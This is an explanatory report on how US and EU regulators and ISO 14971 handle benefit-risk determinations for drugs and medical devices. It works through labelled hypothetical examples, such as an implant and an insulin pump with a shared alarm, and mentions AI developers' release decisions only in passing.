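# Benefit-risk determinations in medical device and drug approval, and how AI developers' release decisions compare

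## What a benefit-risk determination is and who makes it

A benefit-risk determination is a decision about whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. Regulators of drugs and medical devices make these decisions routinely, because almost every product they approve will injure someone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes them when it reviews new drugs and the riskier kinds of new devices, which companies may not sell before that review.

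The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), guidance for the agency's own reviewers and for industry, gives the example of a hypothetical implant for patients with a severe, chronic condition who have tried every other treatment without success. Surgeons implanted the device in every trial participant but switched it on in only half. From the results, the FDA infers that a patient has a 75% chance of a substantial benefit. The chance of dying in the surgery is 1%, a figure from the medical literature rather than the trial. There is also a less than 3% chance that the device will fracture, fail mechanically or provoke a bad reaction in the body. Switching it off does not remove that risk, because the device stays in the patient and is hard to take out. The trial followed participants for only a year, so nobody knows how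 long the benefit lasts. Nobody can predict which patients will benefit, either.

The FDA's conclusion is that it would be "likely to approve the device".

In 1,000 operations, that means about 750 people benefit substantially, about 10 die, and roughly 240 survive risky surgery without getting the benefit they had it for. That is 75 people helped for every death, but someone still has to judge whether this much relief is worth that many deaths. The FDA thinks it is, mostly because the patients' symptoms are severe, they have few if any alternatives, and most patients in the data supplied by the sponsor (the company applying for approval) were willing to take the risk.

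On the worksheet that goes with the example, the reviewer marks "unable to conclude" when weighing the trial evidence, and again after considering the patients' willingness and the lack of alternatives. The reviewer marks "yes" only after limiting the implant to clinicians with specialised training. The FDA's favourable determination therefore applies only to these patients and only when clinicians with that training use the implant.

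### The basic terms

Device makers take much of their vocabulary from ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization wrote for manufacturers.

*Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Risk* is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. A 1% chance of death is a far greater risk than a 1% chance of a rash, so the probability alone doesn't specify the risk. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it have taken effect. For example, if training surgeons to place an implant reduces patient deaths, the risk of death that remains with trained surgeons is part of the implant's residual risk.

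*Benefit* is a good effect on a person's health, on the way clinicians manage patients, or on public health. The manufacturer's profit does not count. This definition is narrower than the definition of harm, which includes damage to property. ISO first defined benefit in the 2019 edition, which also gave more attention to the benefits expected from a device.

An *indication* is the condition and the patients for which the FDA approves a product. The implant's indication covers patients with "condition X" for whom all other treatment options have failed. If the sponsor asked to sell the device to patients who still had a decent alternative, the FDA would have to weigh the benefits and risks again, because the surgery would be just as dangerous but the gain over the alternative would be smaller.

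### Why "safe" does not mean harmless

All drugs can have adverse effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, according to the agency's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The FDA could approve almost nothing if "safe" meant harmless, as it does in ordinary speech. The US Supreme Court described the same practice decades earlier in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Justice Marshall wrote that few if any drugs are free of risk for everyone, and so the head of the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected therapeutic gain justifies the risk of using it.

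The device standard, ISO 14971, similarly defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", according to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*. The standard does not specify acceptable levels of risk, but it requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for what is acceptable.

Under this definition, the same drug can be safe for one disease and unsafe for another. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* page explains that a drug for a life-threatening disease with no other therapy may be approved despite risks that would prevent its approval for a milder condition. Jim Smith, who directs the agency's Office of New Drug Policy, said on the FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that there is generally less tolerance for risk when large numbers of healthy people would take a drug for symptoms that clear up on their own. He also said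 that there is no set formula.

A drug that does not work cannot be safe, because it has no benefit to offset even small harms. Marshall also pointed out that an otherwise harmless drug becomes dangerous when a patient takes it in place of a treatment that works.

Even a fairly low risk can be too high if the benefit is small. The FDA describes a real case of an implantable heart failure monitor that cut patients' time in hospital by about three days but took two days in hospital to implant. Similar devices on the market gave a similar benefit without implantation, and the agency decided that saving one day did not justify the risk of surgical complications. The FDA would probably approve an implant with a 1% death rate but not this one, which is consistent only if "safe" means that a device's benefits outweigh its risks.

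### The two legal tests

For devices, Congress wrote the comparison of benefits and risks into law in 1976, and the wording of that clause is the same today. Section 513(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified in the U.S. Code under *Classification of devices intended for human use*, requires the FDA to judge a device's safety and effectiveness for the people it is meant for, under the conditions of use on the label, by weighing "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness".

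The FDA uses "probable" for the likelihood that a patient will experience a benefit or a harm, and generally reserves it for benefits and risks supported by valid scientific evidence, not theoretical ones. The word does not mean "more likely than not", so a 1% chance of death is a probable risk. A purely theoretical risk usually does not qualify, although the agency may still treat weaker information, such as isolated case reports, as a sign that a device is questionable.

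The statutory standard for drugs is worded differently. Under section 505(d) of the same Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse a drug on any of several grounds, two of which matter most here. It must refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe *or do not show that it is safe*, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the sponsor claims. Substantial evidence means evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The sponsor therefore bears the burden of proving both safety and effectiveness.

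None of those grounds mentions weighing benefits against risks. For drugs, the FDA interprets the word "safe" to include this weighing. In a regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the agency also recognises the need for "a medical risk-benefit judgment" in the final decision, taking into account the severity of the disease.

In 2012 Congress amended section 505(d) to require the FDA to use a structured framework for assessing risks and benefits when it reviews new drugs, so that the agency would consider both consistently and explain its decisions. Congress specified that this requirement does not change the criteria for approval, so a sponsor still has to prove what it had to prove before. The FDA now describes the assessment as an informed judgement about whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, given the uncertainties about both and any measures that could manage the risks.

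### Who decides, and in what order

The manufacturer makes the first assessment. Under ISO 14971, a device manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable for the intended use. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the summary in a drug application to include a concluding discussion of benefits and risks. Manufacturers have an interest in the outcome, which is a good reason for someone else to check their conclusions.

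The FDA checks the manufacturer's benefit-risk determination, and for devices its review covers the manufacturer's decisions about which risks were acceptable. For drugs, the agency mostly relies on the company's data instead of doing its own testing. The FDA also has to decide whether the product should be available to a whole population of patients, which is a different question from whether the maker has controlled the risks. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) describes approval as a judgement that letting the drug onto the market is, all things considered, in the interest of the public's health. Trials before approval are small and short, so the FDA makes that judgement with limited knowledge of the drug's efficacy and much less knowledge of its risks.

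Sometimes the population includes people who will never take the product. For vaccines and other drugs for communicable diseases, the FDA considers the risk of spreading the disease. For controlled substances, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among others who might get hold of the drug.

The doctor and patient make the last decision, and only for that patient. ISO excludes this choice from its standard because some such decisions require a qualified practitioner who knows the patient's state of health, or the patient's own opinion. Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices, a brain implant that replaces the memory of people with dementia, shows how much the regulator can leave to doctors and patients. The surgery alone carries an 8% risk of serious adverse events. The implant helps people in the early stages of dementia much more than those in the advanced stages, who barely improve,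 so the patients with the most to gain have to accept the risk early and live with it longest. The FDA would probably approve the device if the label prominently displayed the 8% figure and only highly trained physicians implanted it. Whether a particular patient should have it would then depend on preference and medical judgement, and some older patients might reasonably decline.

### When the decisions conflict

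Outside a clinical trial, all three parties must normally agree to the use of a new drug. Problems arise when one would agree and another refuses.

The FDA says that it and a drug maker may reach different conclusions from the same data, and that its own reviewers sometimes disagree with each other. Two people can agree on every number in the implant example and still disagree about whether relief for 75 people is worth one death.

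The harder conflict is between the regulator and the patient. In its drug guidance, the FDA acknowledges it may conclude that serious harms across the intended population outweigh a drug's benefits "even if some patients might be willing to accept such risks". It expects to reach this conclusion when the benefit is modest or varies a lot from person to person, and when serious, irreversible harm is hard to predict or prevent.

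A hypothetical example shows why those conditions matter. Suppose a drug brings great relief to one patient in ten, gives the other nine no relief, and destroys the liver of one in fifty. Nobody can tell beforehand who will respond. If 1,000 people take it, 100 get relief and 20 lose their livers. Someone in constant pain might reasonably accept those odds, but the FDA, considering all 1,000 patients, could still refuse approval. Now suppose a blood test identifies the responders, and the liver damage is unrelated to who responds. If only those 100 people take the drug, all of them get relief and about 2 lose their livers, which makes the case for approval much stronger. This is why the FDA says a favourable decision is more likely when the patients who stand to gain most or risk least can be identified.

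The FDA sounds more accommodating about devices, but patients' willingness to accept a risk is one consideration among several and does not guarantee approval. The agency defines an "unreasonable risk" as one that no set of reasonable patients would accept for a probable benefit, and it invites sponsors to submit studies of what patients would accept. In the first implant example, the reviewer took patients' willingness into account and still could not conclude that the benefits outweighed the risks.

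In *Rutherford*, terminally ill cancer patients and their spouses sued for access to Laetrile, a substance from fruit kernels that the FDA had not approved. A federal appeals court sided with them, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" have no sensible meaning for people who will die of cancer regardless of treatment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Marshall wrote that a drug can be effective without curing anyone, for instance by reducing pain, and that a drug is unsafe for anyone, including the dying, if no possible therapeutic benefit offsets its potential to injure. He added that doctors often cannot tell who is terminally ill except in retrospect, so an exemption would include people whom ordinary treatment could have helped.

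That last argument is a good one for a rule that covers a population, but it is much weaker for an individual who really has run out of options. The Court did not claim otherwise. It noted that such patients could still enter carefully regulated trials of experimental drugs, and it left the question of a wider exemption to Congress.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also release products with known risks and justify this by citing the benefits. Their decisions are hard to compare with the FDA's without knowing the FDA's procedure in some detail, so this report describes that procedure first.

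## Judging a device's residual risks under ISO 14971

Before the FDA reviews a new device, the manufacturer decides which of the device's risks are acceptable. ISO 14971 sets out the steps of that decision in order. Clause 4 covers planning, clauses 5 and 6 the assessment of each risk, clause 7 the measures to reduce it, clause 8 all the remaining risks together, and clause 9 a final review before release. Clause 10 covers monitoring after release. The 2019 edition, which ISO confirmed in March 2025, is still current.

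ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), better known as ISO/TR 24971, is a companion to the standard that explains how to apply each clause but sets no requirements. DIN's *Medical devices*, a project page at the German standards institute, gives 6 July 2026 as the start of work on a replacement. ISO (2026) has also published guidance for devices that use machine learning, but it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI.

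This example uses a hypothetical insulin pump and invented figures. The pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin of people with diabetes, who would otherwise inject themselves several times a day. It can deliver too much insulin, which may lower blood sugar enough to cause fainting or a seizure. The tube can also block, and a person who gets no insulin may develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill. An alarm warns of both faults. Among 10,000 people who each use the pump for a year (10,000 patient-years), there are 2 serious over-deliveries and 30 cases of ketoacidosis from blocked tubing. They also have 120 fewer episodes of severe low blood sugar than they would have had on injections.

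### Setting the criteria

Under Clause 4, top management must first write a policy on how the company decides what risk is acceptable. The device's developers then use the policy to set acceptance criteria for the device, which they record in a risk management plan. Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group responsible for the standard, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the criteria must reflect international standards, the regulations wherever the company will sell the device, stakeholders' known concerns and the "state of the art". State of the art here means what people currently accept as good practice in technology and medicine, not necessarily the most advanced technology.

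Suppose the pump's plan allows at most 10 serious events per hazard in 10,000 patient-years. The standard lets the company choose that number, and a careless company could choose 1,000. The state of the art limits this choice somewhat. BSI, the British standards body, which also assesses devices for the European market, explains in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) that a device may fall short of the state of the art if it is more dangerous than the available alternatives and offers no matching gain in benefit.

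Manufacturers have to set the criteria for acceptable risk before they assess the risks because, according to ISO's guidance, the results could otherwise influence the criteria. For example, engineers who already know that blocked tubing causes 30 cases of ketoacidosis might think a limit of 35 is reasonable because the device would meet it.

Sometimes nobody can estimate how probable a harm is, perhaps because it would come from a software fault that no one has triggered yet. The guidance then allows criteria based on severity alone.

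The plan must also contain a method and criteria for judging the overall residual risk, and these can differ from the criteria for single risks. For the pump, the company decides that the total benefit must exceed the total harm, and it counts one case of ketoacidosis as three severe low-sugar episodes. A panel of doctors and pump users chose that ratio before anyone had results.

### Estimating each risk

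The engineers begin by writing down what the pump is for, who will use it and where, and how people will predictably misuse it. Misuse can be deliberate. ISO's guidance describes a single-use device with a warning against reuse. Testing showed that users understood the warning but that some would probably reuse the device anyway. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the risk from reuse like any other, and may need to control it with something other than a label. Leaving a pump's tubing in for a week to save money would be similar misuse.

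The next step is to identify hazards. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous situation* is one that exposes someone to it. Insulin is a hazard even in a sealed vial, but nobody is in a hazardous situation until something exposes them to it, such as a pump delivering too much while its owner is asleep. A device can also create a hazardous situation when it is working properly, as a defibrillator does when it delivers a shock.

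For each hazardous situation, the engineers estimate how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. They can split the probability into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose the pump's tubing blocks 6,000 times in 10,000 patient-years and the alarm catches 95% of the blockages, leaving 300 that nobody notices in time. If one in ten of those leads to ketoacidosis, there are 30 cases. The standard doesn't require this split, but it helps show where to intervene. A better alarm would reduce the number of missed blockages, while teaching people to check their blood sugar more often would reduce the share of them that lead to ketoacidosis.

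The engineers also have to estimate the milder harms. Van Vroonhoven points out that a less severe harm may pose the larger risk because it is so much more probable. BSI adds that the 2019 edition dropped the word "physical" from the definition of harm, so psychological harm may now count. For example, a pump that wakes its owner with false alarms every night could cause psychological harm.

Under Clause 6, the manufacturer then compares the estimated risk with the acceptability criteria. The manufacturer must reduce the risk unless it meets the criteria, in which case it becomes the residual risk.

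### Reducing the risks

The manufacturer must consider three ways of reducing a risk, in a fixed order. The first and best is to design the danger out, for instance by giving the pump a motor that cannot turn fast enough to deliver a dangerous dose. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as the alarm. The last is information for safety, which means warnings, training, and instructions such as "change the tubing every three days".

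The order makes sense because an alarm can break and people can ignore instructions, whereas a motor that can't turn fast enough to cause harm protects everyone without anyone having to act. BSI accepts that good instructions can make some user errors less likely, but it warns manufacturers to be cautious about claiming this and says instructions may not be enough on their own. Merely disclosing a remaining risk on a label does not reduce it.

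The manufacturer must then verify that each measure is in the device and that it works. The pump's engineers tested pumps with working alarms and found that the alarm prevents 95% of the injuries from both hazards.

Clause 7.3 requires the manufacturer to compare the residual risks with the criteria again. Over-delivery causes 2 serious events, against a limit of 10, and passes. Blocked tubing causes 30 and fails, so the engineers have to look for further measures. They try a more sensitive pressure sensor, but it raises so many false alarms that people in the tests switch it off. The standard requires the manufacturer to check whether a measure against one risk creates a new risk or worsens another. The engineers also try several kinds of tubing, and conclude that they can't practicably reduce the number of events below 30.

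### When one risk fails the criteria

If a residual risk fails the acceptability criterion and further reduction is not practicable, clause 7.4 allows the manufacturer to gather data and literature and judge whether the device's benefits outweigh that particular risk.

For the pump, this means comparing 120 severe low-sugar episodes avoided with 30 cases of ketoacidosis caused. The two numbers can't simply be subtracted, because the events are not equally bad. But dividing one by the other gives the *break-even weight*, which is how many times worse one harm must be than the loss of one unit of benefit before the harm outweighs the benefit:

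120 / 30 = 4

The benefit outweighs the harm only if a case of ketoacidosis is less than four times as bad as a severe low-sugar episode. The panel chose a weight of three, so the 30 cases count as 90 episodes, fewer than the 120 avoided, and the blockage risk passes.

This answer depends on both numbers being right. People on injections get ketoacidosis too, so the 30 must include only the cases the pump adds. The 120 needs good clinical evidence, because if the true figure were 80, the break-even weight would be about 2.7 and the risk would fail.

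Some experts would not use a number here at all. Edwin Bills (2021), who has spent more than 20 years in the group that maintains the standard, argues in *ISO 14971:2019* that benefit consists of too many independent factors to compare numerically. He says manufacturers should explain their reasoning in words, considering the type, size, probability and duration of the benefit as well as the alternative treatments. He has a point, since a real pump might also let people sleep better and eat when they like, and the figure of 120 leaves that out. But a company that gives its reasons in words still assumes a weight, even if it never mentions one. If it concludes that the pump's benefit outweighs 30 cases of ketoacidosis, and the only benefit it cites is fewer low-sugar episodes, it has assumed a weight below four. Stating that weight is better because readers of the file can then disagree with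 it.

Benefit and harm are easier to compare when they are the same kind of event. Bills gives the example of an early mechanical heart, though he cites no source for the figures. About 40% of patients died with the device, which was acceptable because 70% died without it. Within a year a competitor had a device with a 30% death rate. The first manufacturer's device was no more dangerous than before, but the company had to withdraw it until it could match that rate, because patients now had a better option.

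If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can change the device or restrict its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If neither works, it has to abandon the device.

### Judging all the risks together

Clause 7.4 applies only to individual risks that fail the criteria. Clause 8 is mandatory and covers all residual risks together, including those that passed. Suppose a device has a dozen small risks, all within the criteria, and no benefit to patients. None of those risks would lead to an analysis under 7.4, so the manufacturer would not have to consider benefit until clause 8.

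Under the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers first judged the overall residual risk against their criteria and could turn to the benefits if it failed. According to van Vroonhoven, it was unclear which criteria applied, which risks to include, and whether the benefits could count in the first step. The 2019 edition replaced this with a single evaluation, in which the manufacturer must always judge the overall residual risk in relation to the benefits of the intended use.

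For the pump, simply adding the over-deliveries changes little. Each one causes a severe low-sugar episode, so 2 over-deliveries cancel 2 of the 120 episodes avoided. The break-even weight falls from 4 to 118/30, or about 3.9.

The shared alarm matters much more. Van Vroonhoven cites a single measure that controls two independent risks as something that might be unacceptable overall even when each risk has passed. The pump's alarm stops 95% of the injuries from both hazards, so without it there would be 40 serious over-deliveries and 600 cases of ketoacidosis. Now suppose a bad component leaves the alarm dead in 2% of pumps, and the owners have no way of knowing. The totals become:

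- over-deliveries: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 40 = 2.76
- ketoacidosis: 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 600 = 41.4

The break-even weight falls to (120 − 2.76) / 41.4, or about 2.8.

| Invented pump, per 10,000 patient-years | Alarm works in every pump | Alarm dead in 2% of pumps | Alarm dead in every pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious over-deliveries | 2 | 2.76 | 40 |
| Ketoacidosis from blocked tubing | 30 | 41.4 | 600 |
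| Severe low-sugar episodes avoided, minus over-deliveries | 118 | 117.24 | 80 |
| Break-even weight | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.13 |

The panel judged one case of ketoacidosis to be as bad as three low-sugar episodes. By that measure, 41.4 cases are as bad as about 124 low-sugar episodes, and the pump avoids only about 117. The pump therefore fails clause 8, although it passed clause 7.4 comfortably.

A careful engineer could have caught this earlier. Expected injuries add up the same way whether or not two hazards share an alarm, and the estimate for each hazard should have included the chance that the alarm fails. But if one engineer works on over-delivery and another on blockages, both may assume that the alarm works, and neither has much reason to check. Clause 8 requires someone to review both analyses together.

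The shared alarm also concentrates the harm in a few users. Of every 10,000 users, the 200 with failed alarms suffer 12 of the 41.4 cases of ketoacidosis. These 200 would be better off with injections unless a case of ketoacidosis were only 0.13 times as bad as a severe low-sugar episode, which nobody believes.

Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating what a risk would be without a control measure that is always part of the design, because the result would be purely theoretical. This saves pointless work for most measures, but it seems like bad advice for a shared one. Engineers who follow it would never calculate the 40 and the 600, which show how much depends on one alarm.

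Because the pump failed clause 8, the manufacturer has to add measures, change the device or narrow its intended use. Suppose the engineers add a daily self-test that finds nine out of ten dead alarms, and users replace those pumps immediately. The share of pumps with a dead alarm then falls to 0.2%, ketoacidosis falls to about 31 cases, and the break-even weight rises to about 3.8. The pump passes again, provided that the self-test doesn't cause new problems.

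ISO/TR 24971 offers only modest help with this evaluation. Bills counts two and a half pages on clause 8, which cover general considerations, the inputs to the evaluation and a list of possible approaches, without recommending any one of them. One approach is to plot all the residual risks on a single chart, which Bills has found useful for understanding a device's risk profile. The manufacturer can also review data and literature on similar devices, or have a team of experts from several fields make the judgement. Bills would include doctors with current experience of the device, experts in product liability insurance, and risk managers from outside the project.

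Using outside reviewers is a good idea, because otherwise the people who chose the criteria and designed the pump also decide whether it passes. The chart would not have helped with the alarm, because it would have shown over-delivery and blockages as separate points without showing that both depended on the same component.

### Disclosure and the final review

Once the overall residual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must disclose the significant residual risks to users in the documents that come with the device. Under the standard, the manufacturer decides which risks are significant. The disclosure is meant to let people choose between this device and another, given the particular patient's condition.

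A device's leaflet may contain both disclosure and information for safety, but disclosure does not count as a measure to reduce risk. "About 3 in 1,000 users a year develop ketoacidosis because of a blocked tube" is disclosure, because it describes a risk that remains even when people use the pump correctly. "Change the tubing every three days" is information for safety, because it gives users a way to avoid an injury.

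Clause 9 requires a review before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer checks that it carried out the plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that it has methods for collecting information after release. Someone with the appropriate authority then signs the risk management report. The reviewers check that the file is complete, so they should be able to trace each hazard from its first estimate through the measures against it to the residual risk. For the pump, the file should include the dead alarm, the self-test that deals with it, and evidence that the self-test works.

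### How the process goes wrong

A company can follow every clause on paper and still reach a bad decision. Someone reading the file afterwards can often tell.

The crudest failure is to change the criteria after seeing the results. The standard requires manufacturers to record changes to the plan, so a reader can compare the date of each criterion with the dates of the tests. A limit just above the measured rate is suspicious, especially if it is new. Some changes are legitimate, since manufacturers have to update their criteria when the state of the art changes. But a safer competitor on the market is a reason to tighten a limit. If the pump's limit went from 10 to 35 in the week the blockage results came in, the manufacturer would find the change very hard to explain.

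Theoretical benefits are harder to spot. Bills reminds manufacturers that all pre-release data are only estimates of what users will experience, but some estimates are much worse than others. One warning sign is a benefit that describes what the device does, such as "adjusts insulin every five minutes", but not what happened to patients. Another is a benefit with no comparator (what the device is measured against). For example, "users had few low-sugar episodes" means little without the number they would have had on injections.

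Risk matrices can hide large differences. A risk matrix is a grid of severity levels against probability levels, usually coloured to show which combinations are acceptable. Suppose the pump's matrix defines "occasional" as 10 to 100 events per 10,000 patient-years. Then 30 and 41.4 cases of ketoacidosis fall in the same square, as would 99. The over-deliveries, at 2 and 2.76, would also stay in one square. The dead alarms would therefore not change the matrix, even though they turn a pass into a fail. Van Vroonhoven stresses that a matrix cannot serve as the acceptance criteria by itself. If a file contains only colours and level names, the reader should ask for the rates behind them. Some manufacturers won't have any, because the standard also allows purely qualitative estimates.

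The last failure is never adding the hazards together, and the process makes this mistake rather easy. Van Vroonhoven advises treating different hazardous situations as separate risks, which is sensible for engineers who need to fix each one. But the pump's limit of 10 applies to each hazard. If the company divides blocked tubing into kinks, insulin crystals, air bubbles and loose connectors, with 7.5 cases each, all four pass and nobody has to do an analysis under 7.4, even though there are still 30 cases of ketoacidosis in total.

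A manufacturer applying Clause 7.4 can also count the same benefit against several risks. For example, a device might prevent 120 bad events but have three risks that fail the acceptability criteria, each causing 50 injuries. Judged separately, each risk has a break-even weight of 120/50, or 2.4, which may well look fine. Together they cause 150 injuries, which lowers the break-even weight to 0.8, so the device does more harm than good even if an injury is only as bad as one of the events it prevents.

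A common method of analysis, failure mode and effects analysis, adds to the problem. Engineers using it work out what happens if each component of a device fails. BSI cautions that this method considers one fault at a time and so may miss injuries caused by several faults together. A failed alarm hurts nobody if the pump's tubing is unblocked, and a working alarm catches most blockages, so neither fault looks very serious alone. BSI suggests supplementing the method with fault tree analysis, which starts from the injury and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An engineer who started from ketoacidosis would quickly reach the alarm, and would reach it again when starting from over-delivery.

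An inadequate evaluation of overall residual risk usually appears in the risk management file as one or two sentences under clause 8, in which the manufacturer concludes that the overall risk is acceptable because every individual risk is. That conclusion doesn't follow, and clause 8 would be unnecessary if it did.

### Stricter rules in the European Union

Under ISO 14971 alone, a manufacturer can stop reducing a risk once the risk meets the criteria for acceptability. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible", beginning with the design. It also requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

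A manufacturer can nearly always add another sensor, so the regulation defines where reducing risks "as far as possible" ends. In the wording given by Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. BSI interprets this as a duty to keep adding measures until they achieve no further reduction or start to do more harm than good. BSI also holds that cost should not justify accepting an unnecessary risk.

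Suppose a second sensor would cut the pump's over-deliveries from 2 to 1. The risk is far below the limit of 10, so the company could leave the sensor out if only the standard applied. In the EU, the company has to include it unless the sensor causes some other harm, such as stopping the pump so often that people miss insulin they need.

The regulation also requires any risk to be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient", whereas clause 7.4 would let a manufacturer make that comparison only for risks that fail its own criteria. Bills sees no conflict, since a company can do the additional analysis wherever a regulator requires it. Van Vroonhoven also sees none, because the company's policy has to take local law into account. A company that sells in Europe would write "as far as possible" into its policy and base its criteria on that policy.

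That reconciles the two texts, but it makes the limit of 10 much less important. In Europe, a risk above 10 still needs a special justification, but a risk below 10 must be reduced further if possible.

The European Union also requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks, whereas the standard requires them to disclose only significant ones. BSI noted in 2019 that another passage of the EU regulation implies that some risks need not be disclosed. It decided to accept either approach until clearer guidance appeared, provided that manufacturers who disclose only some risks document their reasons.

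The regulation is in force, and the European Union lists the consolidated version of 19 July 2026 as current. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would amend it to reduce the burden on manufacturers, so the exact wording may change.

### The FDA's 2026 quality system rule

In the United States, manufacturers have more freedom in how they manage risk. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) says that a new quality system rule, which took effect on 2 February 2026, "now specifically requires risk management". The rule gives legal force to ISO 13485, a standard for how device makers run their quality systems. Manufacturers must document at least one process for managing risk as they develop and produce a device, and keep records of what they do.

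The change is smaller than it sounds. An FDA spokesperson explained in RAPS's *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2 year transition* that the old rule already mentioned risk analysis in its section on design. The new rule brings risk into requirements throughout the quality system. The FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) maintains that this does not fundamentally change what manufacturers must do.

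The rule does not require ISO 14971. FDA officials said this at a public meeting in January 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers may use any appropriately validated process and any suitable tools, and they don't have to express risk in numbers, although one official called data "very, very useful" where they exist. The pump's manufacturer could therefore satisfy the rule without calculating a break-even weight. Most companies will probably use ISO 14971 anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Final Rule Harmonizes Medical Device Quality System Regulation with International Standard* describes this as prudent, since the FDA formally recognises the standard.

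The change to inspections may be more important. FDA inspectors now evaluate whether a company uses risk management effectively, which is a harder test than having the right documents. They can also read management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits, which the old rule exempted from inspection. The FDA has confirmed that this includes records from before February 2026. If managers loosened a limit after seeing the test results, the minutes of a management review are a likely place to find out why.

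## Showing that the benefit is real

The case for the insulin pump depended on the 120 episodes of severe low blood sugar that it prevented. Its manufacturer has a motive to overestimate that number, so US rules limit what a company may count as a benefit.

### What counts for a device

When the FDA judges a device, it relies only on *valid scientific evidence*. Federal regulations, which the FDA quotes in its device guidance, define this broadly to include well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale. Qualified experts must be able to conclude from the evidence, "fairly and responsibly", that there is reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. The regulations exclude unsubstantiated opinions and reports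 with too little detail to evaluate.

Theoretical benefits generally don't count either. Suppose the pump's maker reasons that steadier insulin should mean less kidney damage after 20 years. That may well be true, but if nobody has measured it, the maker can't weigh it against the cases of ketoacidosis.

Some valid evidence comes from the laboratory. The FDA says that for some implants, engineering tests provide the best long-term evidence, because they can simulate many years of use while clinical studies follow patients for a limited time. Such a test could show that the pump's motor will last ten years, but not that people who use the pump have fewer low-sugar episodes.

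The FDA then assesses the type of benefit (such as longer life, better function or relief from symptoms), its magnitude, the probability that a patient will experience it, and its duration. The agency considers magnitude and probability together because a large benefit to a few patients may justify a risk that a small benefit to a few would not.

The same average benefit can be spread across many patients or concentrated in a few. Among 10,000 pump users, 120 fewer episodes could mean that 120 people each avoid one episode, or that 12 people each avoid ten. In the second case, a narrower indication could spare the other 9,988 the risk of a blocked tube if doctors could identify the 12 beforehand.

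Duration matters partly because a treatment that wears off has to be repeated. Each repetition may add risk, and the benefit may shrink each time.

### What counts for a drug

Drug sponsors have to meet a narrower standard. Substantial evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, so a collection of case histories is not enough. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, explains that these investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect, biased observation and changes in the disease that would have happened anyway. For example, people who join a trial when their back pain is at its worst will often feel better a month later, whatever they take.

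A well-controlled trial has a comparison group and usually assigns patients to the groups at random. It is usually blinded, meaning neither the patients nor the investigators know who is getting the drug. The sponsor specifies the main analysis in advance.

A trial designed with all these features can still fail to qualify. In one of the FDA's examples, a noticeable effect of the drug reveals who is taking it, and the main outcome is how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who know they are on the drug may try harder. In another example, so many patients drop out that the missing data could account for the result.

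The effect must also be clinically meaningful in the FDA's judgement. A very large trial can detect a real difference that is too small for any patient to care about, although the FDA accepts that even a small effect on survival may matter.

In the summary of benefits and risks that goes with a drug application, the sponsor must explain why the benefits exceed the risks. The FDA recommends that this summary give the size, statistical uncertainty, and duration of each important effect, and discuss how patients in ordinary practice may differ from those in the trials. Sponsors can add studies of the trade-offs patients would accept, but these can't make up for a lack of substantial evidence.

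### Choosing the comparator, the patients and the length of the trial

The sponsor's choices when designing a trial largely determine how impressive the benefit will look.

Beating a placebo shows that a drug works, but it doesn't show that patients should switch from what they already take. The FDA suggests comparing a drug with an approved treatment when it may be critical to know whether the drug's benefit-risk balance is acceptable relative to that treatment. A sponsor can still make this comparison too easy. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) acknowledge that critics have faulted the agency for letting manufacturers test new drugs against drugs that Americans no longer use. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

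Some sponsors run a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Two drugs can have similar results because both work or because neither does, so the result is credible only if the existing drug had a large and consistent effect in earlier trials with similar patients.

A sponsor may also compare trial patients with people outside the trial, such as those treated years earlier. The FDA considers the potential for bias in these comparisons high, but it can accept one if the two groups are very similar, the usual course of the disease is well known, and the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

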